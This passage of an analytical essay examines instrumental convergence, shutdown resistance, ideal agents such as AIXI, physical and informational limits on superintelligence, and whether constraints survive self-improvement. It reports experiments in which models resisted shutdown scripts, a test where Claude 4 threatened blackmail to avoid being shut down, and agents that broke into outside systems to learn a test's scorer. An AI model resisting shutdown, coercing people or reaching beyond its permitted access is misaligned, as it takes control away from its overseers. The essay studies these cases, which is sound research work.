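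An agent that picked one of the four end states at random would also avoid shutdown 75% of the time, and so would one that always went to the worst state. The figure therefore doesn't require an optimal agent, which helps to answer the objection that real AI systems never follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a parameter. They include every decision-maker whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. But if an agent that chooses at random gets the same 75%, the figure comes from treating every assignment of rewards as equally likely, not from anything a superintelligence would work out about the usefulness of survival.

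Training doesn't make every rearrangement equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose training made S the best end state in nine out of ten cases when an operator asked for a shutdown. The probability of continuing would then be 10%, no matter how many end states could be reached by continuing.

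Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to take training into account in 2023. They assumed that a system learns some reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it meets in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Under these assumptions, training doesn't constrain the rewards in a new situation, so counting gives much the same result as before. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will also leave an unattended albino snake alone, even though they have never seen one and could steal it, kill it or scare children with it. Current AI systems likewise learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

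This is a good objection to the assumption that all reward functions are equally likely. But it doesn't show that a system will generalise as its developers hoped, which was the problem with the robot and the red paint. An unequal distribution of goals could make shutdown avoidance more or less likely than the theorem suggests, depending on what training rewarded.

Turner has since become more cautious. In his *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that trained systems would tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". In a 2024 post under the name TurnTrout, he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems", which he blamed on the widespread idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. The theorems are still valid, but he had come to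 doubt that they describe the systems that training produces.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that the desires of an imagined superintelligence, Sia, are random. He represents her desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be. He then draws this function at random, gives Sia a decision with n options, and checks whether she has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular one. This is a weak test, because an option can pass it even if Sia will probably not choose it.

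Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

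Sia would favour having more choices without favouring survival, because her desires are about the whole world, which carries on without her. A decision that ends her existence can still lead to many different futures that she might care about. The toy case puts all of these futures into the single state S, which is part of why shutdown does so badly there.

Gallow's other main objection is that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or improving her own mind first would delay the delivery.

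One reply is that a superintelligence could gain resources so easily that doing so would be worthwhile for almost any goal. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so to claim that Sia's costs are low is to assume something about her desires. That is true of costs in general, but for many goals the relevant cost is time or the risk of failure, and greater ability reduces both. Greater ability helps less in the milk example, where any detour is a loss.

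*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges even the subgoal that Gallow's result supports, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The two positions are compatible, since Gallow finds only that preserving goals is more likely than chance.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Most people seek some power, few seek it at great expense to others, and almost nobody wants to rule the world.

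An AI might lack such scruples if its goals were misaligned, but Thorstad points out that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Real examples are more serious, though still far from catastrophic. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems understand more. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model interprets the instruction better than a literal-minded optimiser would,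 but its answer is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with real options.

Several philosophers think the critics have weakened the thesis without defeating it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals. They also agree with part of his conclusion, since states seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming that goals are random. It treats the possibility of a human override as a disadvantage to a system whatever its goal, which gives the system an incentive to reduce that possibility. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size doesn't yield a prediction.

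*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. The claim may not be much use for prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals, an observer can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. A laboratory may give more power to an agent that wants to cure a disease, and a television station to one that wants to win an election. But the claim becomes more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that controls everything has both.

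This weakens Thorstad's comparison with people, almost none of whom have ever had a realistic chance of ruling the world. It also makes the thesis hard to test, because it predicts much less about the systems available for experiments than about superintelligences.

### Requests to stop

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved a result about shutdown that doesn't involve random goals. He made six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans ahead. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen while its shutdown button stays unpressed, it will reliably stop anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it will press the button itself. Such an agent will therefore resist shutdown whenever it expects to achieve more by staying on, whatever its task.

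In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad compares this agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An AI system could similarly prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop when someone asks it to. A request is also evidence, because people who urgently want a system to shut down may know about a danger it has missed. A system that cared about avoiding the danger would take this into account. Both replies require the system to care about people or what they want, which nobody can yet verify. Thorstad thinks that those who expect it not to care need to argue for this, not assume it.

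Predictions of this kind also give engineers something specific to prevent. Building on Thornley's work, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer games. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button to extend the game. After training, they collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and chose between the shorter and longer game more or less at random. An agent with no preference for a longer game has no reason to resist shutdown to get one.

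Thorstad objects that the method has a drawback. Such an agent still chooses the shorter game about half the time even if the longer one contains a thousand more coins. A version running a hospital's computers would be indifferent between finishing a year's work and stopping after a day. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely resistance would otherwise be, so the disputed prediction matters even to people who would rather build a solution than argue about the theory.

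### The evolutionary critique

Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects instrumental convergence for two reasons. The first is that the drives on Bostrom's list belong to living things. An organism has to maintain itself, and natural selection eliminated those that didn't compete for resources. But the staff and equipment of a data centre maintain an AI system, and developers select systems for being useful. Heylighen argues that, if anything, this makes them submissive, and that the real danger is a chatbot that encourages its user's delusions.

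This is a strong argument against assuming that AI systems will have an instinct for survival or dominance, but Omohundro and Bostrom never relied on such an instinct. They argued that a system with no fear of death would still avoid shutdown if shutdown prevented it from finishing its task. A delivery company protects its vans for a similar reason, since it needs them to make deliveries.

Heylighen's second reason addresses this reply. To pursue a goal like removing all obstacles, a system would have to consider an endless list of them, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs, along with every way of dealing with each one and every interaction between those. No physically possible computer could check every combination. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves per turn over 60 turns give some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. In his view, organisms and language models avoid this problem because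 their many learned values restrict them to options that are plausible in context, which excludes turning people into paperclips.

The chess example undermines his conclusion. Stockfish can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, but it wins anyway because it looks at a tiny fraction of them and evaluates the positions well enough. Heylighen acknowledges such shortcuts but argues that they don't transfer easily between domains. But a company can buy insurance, hire guards and build up savings without listing every obstacle it might face, because money and spare capacity help with problems that nobody has foreseen.

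His account of language models is harder to dismiss. If a model chooses each step because it is plausible given human writing, its subgoals come from that writing and not from a calculation of what would serve its final goal. This may not be reassuring, because people in that writing also lie, seize power and fight for their lives. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that when AI systems act to preserve themselves in experiments, they are most likely reproducing a pattern from training text full of human self-preservation.

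### What AI systems have done so far

Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

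When the experimenters then told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. When they added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the figure dropped to 2%.

One explanation is that shutdown would have kept the models from finishing the task. Omohundro described this mechanism, which requires no fear of death. Another is that the models misunderstood what the experimenters wanted, since their instructions clearly told them to solve the problems but at first didn't tell them to accept shutdown. The results for GPT-5 and o3 fit the second explanation better, because one extra sentence would change the behavior of a system that was trying to follow its instructions, but would give a system bent on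 finishing its task no reason to stop resisting.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the test with three leading models in 2025. Resistance disappeared when the team explained that the models could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the team told them that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that.

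Thorstad adds that this is one task, that nobody would have been harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He is right that the result isn't evidence that models would resist in a catastrophe. But Grok 4 didn't follow a clarified instruction in two thirds of cases, which is somewhat worrying because people who need to stop a dangerous system may not have time to find the right wording.

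A scenario from 2025 is even harder to interpret. Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It may have been protecting its ability to act, or it may have continued a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. It is hard to tell which, because the experiment supplied both the threat and the means of blackmail.

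In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

A supporter of instrumental convergence could point out that knowing how a test is scored is useful for nearly any goal that depends on the result, and that the agents gained access to systems outside the test to find out. But the agents all came from one company, which had trained them to do well on tests, and this was a test of hacking. They may have learned to look for the scorer because doing so had worked before. In that case, the behaviour would be a product of their training, and we shouldn't expect it from agents with very different goals. METR also did not judge the main motive to be survival or accumulating resources,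 the subgoals that worry Bostrom most.

The incident can't refute the thesis either. Agents that don't try to gain lasting power may have no use for it, or they may not be capable enough for the attempt to be worthwhile. The second explanation wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. A better test would be to give many systems trained towards very different goals the same chance to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and check whether they took it more often as they became more capable.

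## Upper limits from ideal agents, physics and missing data

Every test of instrumental convergence so far has used systems well below superintelligence, and these may be a poor guide to one. Genewein and colleagues therefore reason about superintelligence both by extrapolating present trends and by working down from the theoretical maximum, an ideal agent called AIXI. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Together, these increase effective compute about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. They also use AIXI because a superintelligence could turn out very different from anything these trends suggest.

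Any limit on the ideal agent, or on every physical machine, also applies to a superintelligence, whenever it arrives and whatever its goals. Such limits certainly exist, but it is less clear whether they are tight enough to rule out anything people worry about.

### The AIXI equation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, invented AIXI. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Its main drawback, he says, is that no computer can run it.

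AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a number r, the reward. In a game of chess, for example, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. If the agent's life lasts m cycles, it chooses its action in cycle k by an equation that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits into one line:

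```
a_k = arg max     Σ     ...  max     Σ     (r_k + ... + r_m)  Σ  2^(-ℓ(q))
        a_k    o_k r_k       a_m  o_m r_m                     q
```

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards, so it describes one way the world might work. The last sum includes every program that fits the agent's whole history and the possible future under consideration. AIXI doesn't know which program is true, so it learns by dropping each one that makes a wrong prediction.

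The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of program q, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI's prior, the set of weights it starts with before any observations, assigns a higher probability to simple worlds than to complicated ones.

The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The remaining sums average that total over everything the agent might observe, and each "max" picks the best action at that step. The sums and the "max" steps alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next.

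Suppose AIXI must make one last choice, between a left and a right button, and only two programs still fit its history. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The second is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The first program is two bits shorter, so its weight is four times as large, which makes the probabilities 80% and 20%. Left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and right has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI presses left.

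AIXI gets the highest possible average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This average is called the Legg-Hutter score, and Genewein and colleagues use it as their formal measure of intelligence. They note that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI in a particular environment or on a particular set of benchmarks. So AIXI's score is an upper limit on general ability, but not on specific skills such as hacking or persuasion.

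The theory does limit how fast anything can learn. AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, but it still makes some. A superintelligence therefore can't work out an unfamiliar world from almost no data unless it happens to start with the right assumptions.

Nobody can build AIXI, because undecidability rules out computing its equation, just as it rules out a general test for harm. Programmers can approximate AIXI, and one approximation learned to play Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. But Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains in intelligence. Anything engineers could build would therefore fall far short of AIXI, and we can't use the theory to work out how far short a real superintelligence would fall.

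### The reward comes from outside

AIXI's only goal in the equation is to collect reward, which the environment supplies. If the sign of every reward in the button example were reversed, the expected values would be −0.8 and −0.6, and AIXI would press right. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a "twin sister" of AIXI that collects as little reward as possible. This agent plans exactly as well as AIXI, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one into the other. For agents of this type, at least, this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in mathematical form.

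Hutter imagines putting AIXI into a humanoid robot. Its reward would depend partly on its battery level and the state of its body, and partly on a human teacher. He expects it would probably improve itself, and make copies of itself if it believed they would serve its goals. He also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher as ways it might get more reward. He leaves open whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or a psychopath, and calls many such questions "essentially unexplored".

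These predictions are another case of instrumental convergence, with the advantage that someone could in principle prove or refute them for a precisely defined agent. Threatening the teacher is useful to this agent because the teacher controls its reward. A system that had learned to care about something other than a reward signal wouldn't have this motive.

### The same reward, different behaviour

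Even a complete description of the reward doesn't determine what AIXI does, because its actions also depend on its prior. The prior is based on the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal computer U that runs them.

The choice of U hardly matters for prediction alone. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing U alters the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

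Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". To construct it, one chooses any computable rule of behaviour, such as always pressing the left button, and a small number ε, then adds one hypothesis to AIXI's beliefs with a very large weight. According to this hypothesis, the world is ordinary as long as the agent follows the rule, but the first time it breaks the rule it goes to "hell", where every reward is 0 forever.

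If ε is 0.1, the construction gives the hell hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 91%. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI can then expect an average reward of at most about 0.09 if it breaks the rule, even if the ordinary world would reward it perfectly. If following the rule brings an average of 0.3, AIXI will follow it. Both hypotheses make identical predictions until AIXI disobeys, so the probability stays at 91% however much it observes, and it never finds out that hell doesn't exist.

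With the wrong prior, AIXI can do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the dogma is a rule that gets one in three right. AIXI will follow the rule, although tossing a coin would get half right. Leike and Hutter also prove that if the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any behaviour, some prior makes AIXI behave that way. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of U.

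Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, but it is hard to reject on those grounds because nobody has managed to define "natural". One idea is to accept only computers that can easily imitate a standard one. When ε is 0.1, the dogmatic computer passes this test because it needs just four extra bits to imitate the standard one. Another test requires that the standard computer can easily imitate the dogmatic one. This excludes only rules that take a long description, so it would still allow a short rule such as "never press the right button". Both tests also assume that somebody has already chosen the standard computer. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds another bad prior and leaves the choice open.

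A better remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that gave the ordinary world a 9% probability would eventually act on that hypothesis and discover that disobedience was harmless. But some dangers are real, and Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to explore thoroughly has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

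So two ideal agents with the same reward and the same experience can behave differently forever. To predict what either will do, an observer would have to know its prior as well as its reward, and neither is written down in a trained system.

### Physical limits of computation

Any real machine also has to obey physics. Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits.

| Limit | What it restricts | Size |
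|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast a signal can travel | About 10 cm during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor |
| Landauer's principle | The energy needed to erase information | About 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | How fast matter can process information | About 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram |
| Bekenstein bound | How much information fits into a finite space with finite energy | About 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for a kilogram within a radius of one metre |

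Landauer's principle is the easiest to compare with present hardware. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, nobody can tell afterwards whether the cell held a 0 or a 1. The lost information has to leave the machine as heat, and the minimum amount is

E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

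How far hardware is from this limit depends on whether the gap is measured per gate switch or per token. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a modern logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times the minimum energy each time it switches. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a polemic against the growth of AI, puts the typical figure at 100,000. For each token a language model generates, *Photons = Tokens* puts the gap at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. A token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, each of which erases many bits, and this figure counts all of that arithmetic as waste. The per-gate figure shows how much more efficient chips could become, but most of the remaining gap could close only if generating a token took much less arithmetic.

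If the energy per switch halved every two years, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 33 years. Landauer's limit therefore doesn't constrain forecasts of an Automated Coder within the next decade.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the human brain's energy efficiency about a million times below Landauer's limit. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each, so at the limit it could do the work of 50 trillion. This comparison is rough, because the paper measures the brain in arithmetic operations and the limit in single bits. But even if each operation means erasing a thousand bits, the data centre could do the work of 50 billion brains, several times the world's population, so the limit doesn't exclude much.

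More realistic limits are tighter. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer can reach Landauer's minimum only by staying in equilibrium throughout. Any calculation that finishes in a finite time therefore uses more energy, and faster ones use more still. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) uses the energy needed to charge and discharge a transistor as a more realistic minimum. But that minimum applies only to transistors, and a superintelligence might design something else.

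Cooling the computer doesn't help much on Earth. At 0.015 K, erasing a bit takes 20,000 times less energy than at 300 K. But the heat then has to be moved from the cold computer to its warm surroundings, and the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for that too. Together, erasing the bit and moving the heat take at least exactly as much energy as erasing the bit at room temperature. The principle applies only to erasing information, however, so a computer that never discarded any could in theory avoid this energy use altogether.

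Genewein and colleagues concede that limits like these don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Limits from complexity theory don't easily settle this either, because they show that some problems take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and approximate solutions often work well in practice. The slowness of the physical world seems a more relevant limit. A superintelligence that couldn't simulate a human body accurately enough would have to wait for the results of a medical trial, just as automated AI researchers have to wait for their training runs.

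### Chaos and steering

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything and all the laws of motion, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no real intelligence could do this, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially.

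Pinball is a simple example. Suppose uncertainty about the ball's position grows fivefold each time it bounces off an obstacle. After n bounces it has grown by a factor of 5ⁿ, so to forecast twelve bounces, a player has to measure the starting position

5¹² ≈ 244 million

times more finely than the accuracy he wants at the end. To know the final position to within a millimetre, he would need the starting position to within four trillionths of a metre, which is much smaller than an atom.

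Measuring a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine bounces to the forecast. Quantum mechanics eventually prevents any more precise measurement, so greater intelligence can't extend the forecast much beyond that limit. Weather forecasts have a similar problem. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations do worse than guessing from historical averages.

Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as they do with climate averages, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

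Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may give people some protection from manipulation by a superintelligence. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the whole brain does too, a superintelligence may be unable to predict how someone will respond to what it tells them, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They say the questions about the whole brain are at least partly unsolved.

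Readers who replied to them objected that an agent doesn't have to forecast what it can steer. People can't predict next month's weather, but they build houses that keep out the rain whenever it comes. Con artists succeed without any theory of their victims' neurons. A good pinball player keeps the ball where he can reach it with the flippers, without calculating twelve bounces ahead. If he can watch the ball and correct its path after every bounce, he only has to predict one bounce at a time. His measurements then have to be five times finer than the accuracy he wants, instead of the 244 million times finer needed to predict twelve bounces. Chaos can even make steering easier, because a tiny push has large effects later.

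Other readers pointed out that an agent soon loses control of a chaotic system if it can't keep observing it and intervening. One reader suggested that if someone's mind is chaotic in this way, a retreat in nature might be enough to clear it of a manipulator's influence. People who observe and react faster than the agent may also be able to cancel out its interventions, even with much less intelligence.

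The second group seems right about what chaos does, but chaos protects people only from an agent that can observe and do little. A superintelligence on a sealed computer that can send only one message to the outside world would have trouble planning events a year ahead. One that talks to millions of people every day can correct its course after each conversation. Chaos is therefore a reason to restrict what a system can observe and do.

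### What more computation cannot recover

Sometimes the obstacle is that nobody has collected the relevant data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses what economists call identification problems, which don't shrink as the sample grows. In a May 2024 opinion poll, for example, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded.

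Let p be the support among respondents and s the share of people who respond. If nothing is known about the others, anywhere between none and all of them could support Trump, so his true support lies between

p · s and p · s + (1 − s)

which for this poll runs from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same. Neither would a faster computer or a cleverer analyst, because the answers of the people who didn't respond aren't in the data.

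Only a different kind of data or an additional assumption can narrow this range. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond would vote like similar people who do, which reduces the range to a single number, 54.4%. Dominitz and Manski consider this assumption unbelievable. A weaker assumption might be that Trump's support differs by at most five percentage points between the two groups. His overall support would then lie between about 49.5% and 59.3%, so the poll wouldn't establish that he had a majority. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

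The same problem arises whenever someone has to choose between two courses of action. A doctor can't observe what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment. Randomised trials largely solve this when patients follow their instructions and stay until the end, but patients often don't. Climate scientists have only one climate history to learn from, and several models fit it reasonably well.

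AIXI would give a precise answer in all these cases, but where the data don't determine one, its answer would come from its preference for short programs. Dominitz and Manski see no good reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they think people disagree about what "simple" means. Leike and Hutter's result makes the second point mathematically precise.

Dominitz and Manski also claim that AI based on current machine learning won't do better than people at finding believable assumptions. This claim is less convincing than their argument about the data. They base it on published machine-learning methods, which mostly fill gaps with artificial values, and they don't report testing any AI system on such a problem. A language model trained on Manski's books could calculate the ranges above. They say it would be "foolhardy" to insist that a different form of intelligence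 will never find a better approach.

Missing data, like chaos, mainly limits a system that can't act. A superintelligence that can act could often collect new data. It might persuade more people to answer a poll, find administrative records, or run a better trial.

Missing data also limits anyone trying to predict a superintelligence. Dominitz and Manski count extrapolation from one population to another as a missing-data problem, and every AI system that researchers have tested belongs to a different population from the superintelligence they want to predict. More experiments on present models would describe those models more precisely, but forecasters would still have to assume how much behaviour can change as capability rises. That assumption is easier to believe if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last one tested, and much harder if the system has redesigned itself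 many times since the last test.

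## Whether a constraint survives self-improvement

Before an intelligence explosion, people can only test the systems that would start it. Suppose one of them reliably follows a constraint, such as never sending data outside its own network. If it designs a more capable successor, which designs another, the constraint has to hold in every later generation to be of much use. People may not understand the later designs well enough to check this themselves, so a lot depends on how well each system can evaluate the next.

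### Trusting a smarter successor

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have studied this problem for more than a decade. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers might be able to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying what the general will do would be much harder, because it has far more freedom and comes up with strategies that nobody expected.

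A system (the "parent") that designs a successor smarter than itself can't predict every decision the successor will make, just as people can't in Yampolskiy's argument. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) is named after the kind of reasoning a parent needs in place of such predictions, which has to be reliable even if the successor is far more intelligent.

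This reasoning has to be general, because the parent can't approve the successor's actions one at a time. But it might be able to show that any action the successor takes will meet a certain standard.

The more often a system modifies itself, the more reliable the reasoning behind each change has to be. For a 99% chance that the constraint survives a billion changes, each change can carry at most about a one in a hundred billion risk of removing it. Ordinary judgement is far less reliable than that, but a mathematical proof might be reliable enough.

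### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore studied agents that act only on proofs, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). In a simple version, the parent has a mathematical theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of deduction. It takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Now it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it would like to reason as follows:

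1. The successor acts only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's program. For the second step, it would have to prove in T that T is always right, because it acts only on what it can prove in T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes this impossible, even though the parent already relies on T for all its own decisions.

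Löb's theorem applies to any theory T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. The notation □P means "T proves P", so the conditional "if □P, then P" means that P is true if T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it also proves P. If T proved the conditional for every statement, it would prove it for 0 = 1, and would therefore prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent theory can't do.

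The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then P." The proof assumes that T proves "if T proves P, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, and T includes enough arithmetic to carry out the check, so T also proves □L.
2. L amounts to "if □L, then P". Together with □L, this gives P. So if T proves L, it also proves P.
3. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if □L, then □P".
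4. Adding the assumption gives "if □L, then P".
5. That is L itself. So T proves L, and by step 2 it proves P.

Researchers call the resulting problem for the parent the Löbian obstacle. It also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like L. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

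### Why each successor needs a weaker theory

A parent can still approve a successor whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can complete all three steps of the argument for a successor that uses T₀. But the successor lacks those axioms, so it can't approve another system that uses T₀.

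Builders who want a hundred successors therefore have to start with a system that uses T₁₀₀. The later systems use T₉₉, T₉₈ and so on down to T₀, where the chain ends. A later system could be much faster than its parent and much better at finding proofs, but because its theory is weaker, it would be unable to prove some things that its parent could.

In 2016, when the funder Open Philanthropy was deciding on a grant to MIRI, an anonymous reviewer suggested something like having the builders start with a number far larger than anyone will ever need. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that finite chains help "in a sense" but don't address the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning fail when an agent applies them to itself, and it wasn't planning to run agents built on finite chains.

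That is a good reason for a theorist to keep looking, but an engineer might be satisfied with the large number. The drawback is that somebody has to believe all the added axioms. Another reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews*, describes a MIRI prototype that can reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on. It can go deeper if its users accept a stronger assumption about infinite sets.

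Builders could also lower the standard for approval. The parent would have to prove only that the successor acts on proofs in T and builds only systems with the same rule, not that the successor's actions are safe. It can prove this without proving that T is always right. The people who chose T still have to trust it, but they only have to decide this once for all generations. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) makes a related proposal to require a proof for every change that software makes to itself. People could then prove things about the system even though it keeps changing.

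The drawback of a fixed rule is that no generation can ever improve its logic. The rule also has to define what counts as building a successor. For example, if a system advises engineers who then train a new model, it isn't obvious whether the rule covers that model.

Trusting successors without any reason doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that agents that do this may put off a task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it is certain that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

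### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, while most reasoning is about what is probable. But Soares and Fallenstein warn that self-reference causes many of the same obstacles in early probabilistic logics. For example, an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly runs into a contradiction when it assigns one to the sentence "The probability that I assign to this sentence is below 50%." If it assigns 40%, the sentence is true and the agent knows this, so it should have assigned 100%. If it assigns 60%, the sentence is false and it should have assigned 0%.

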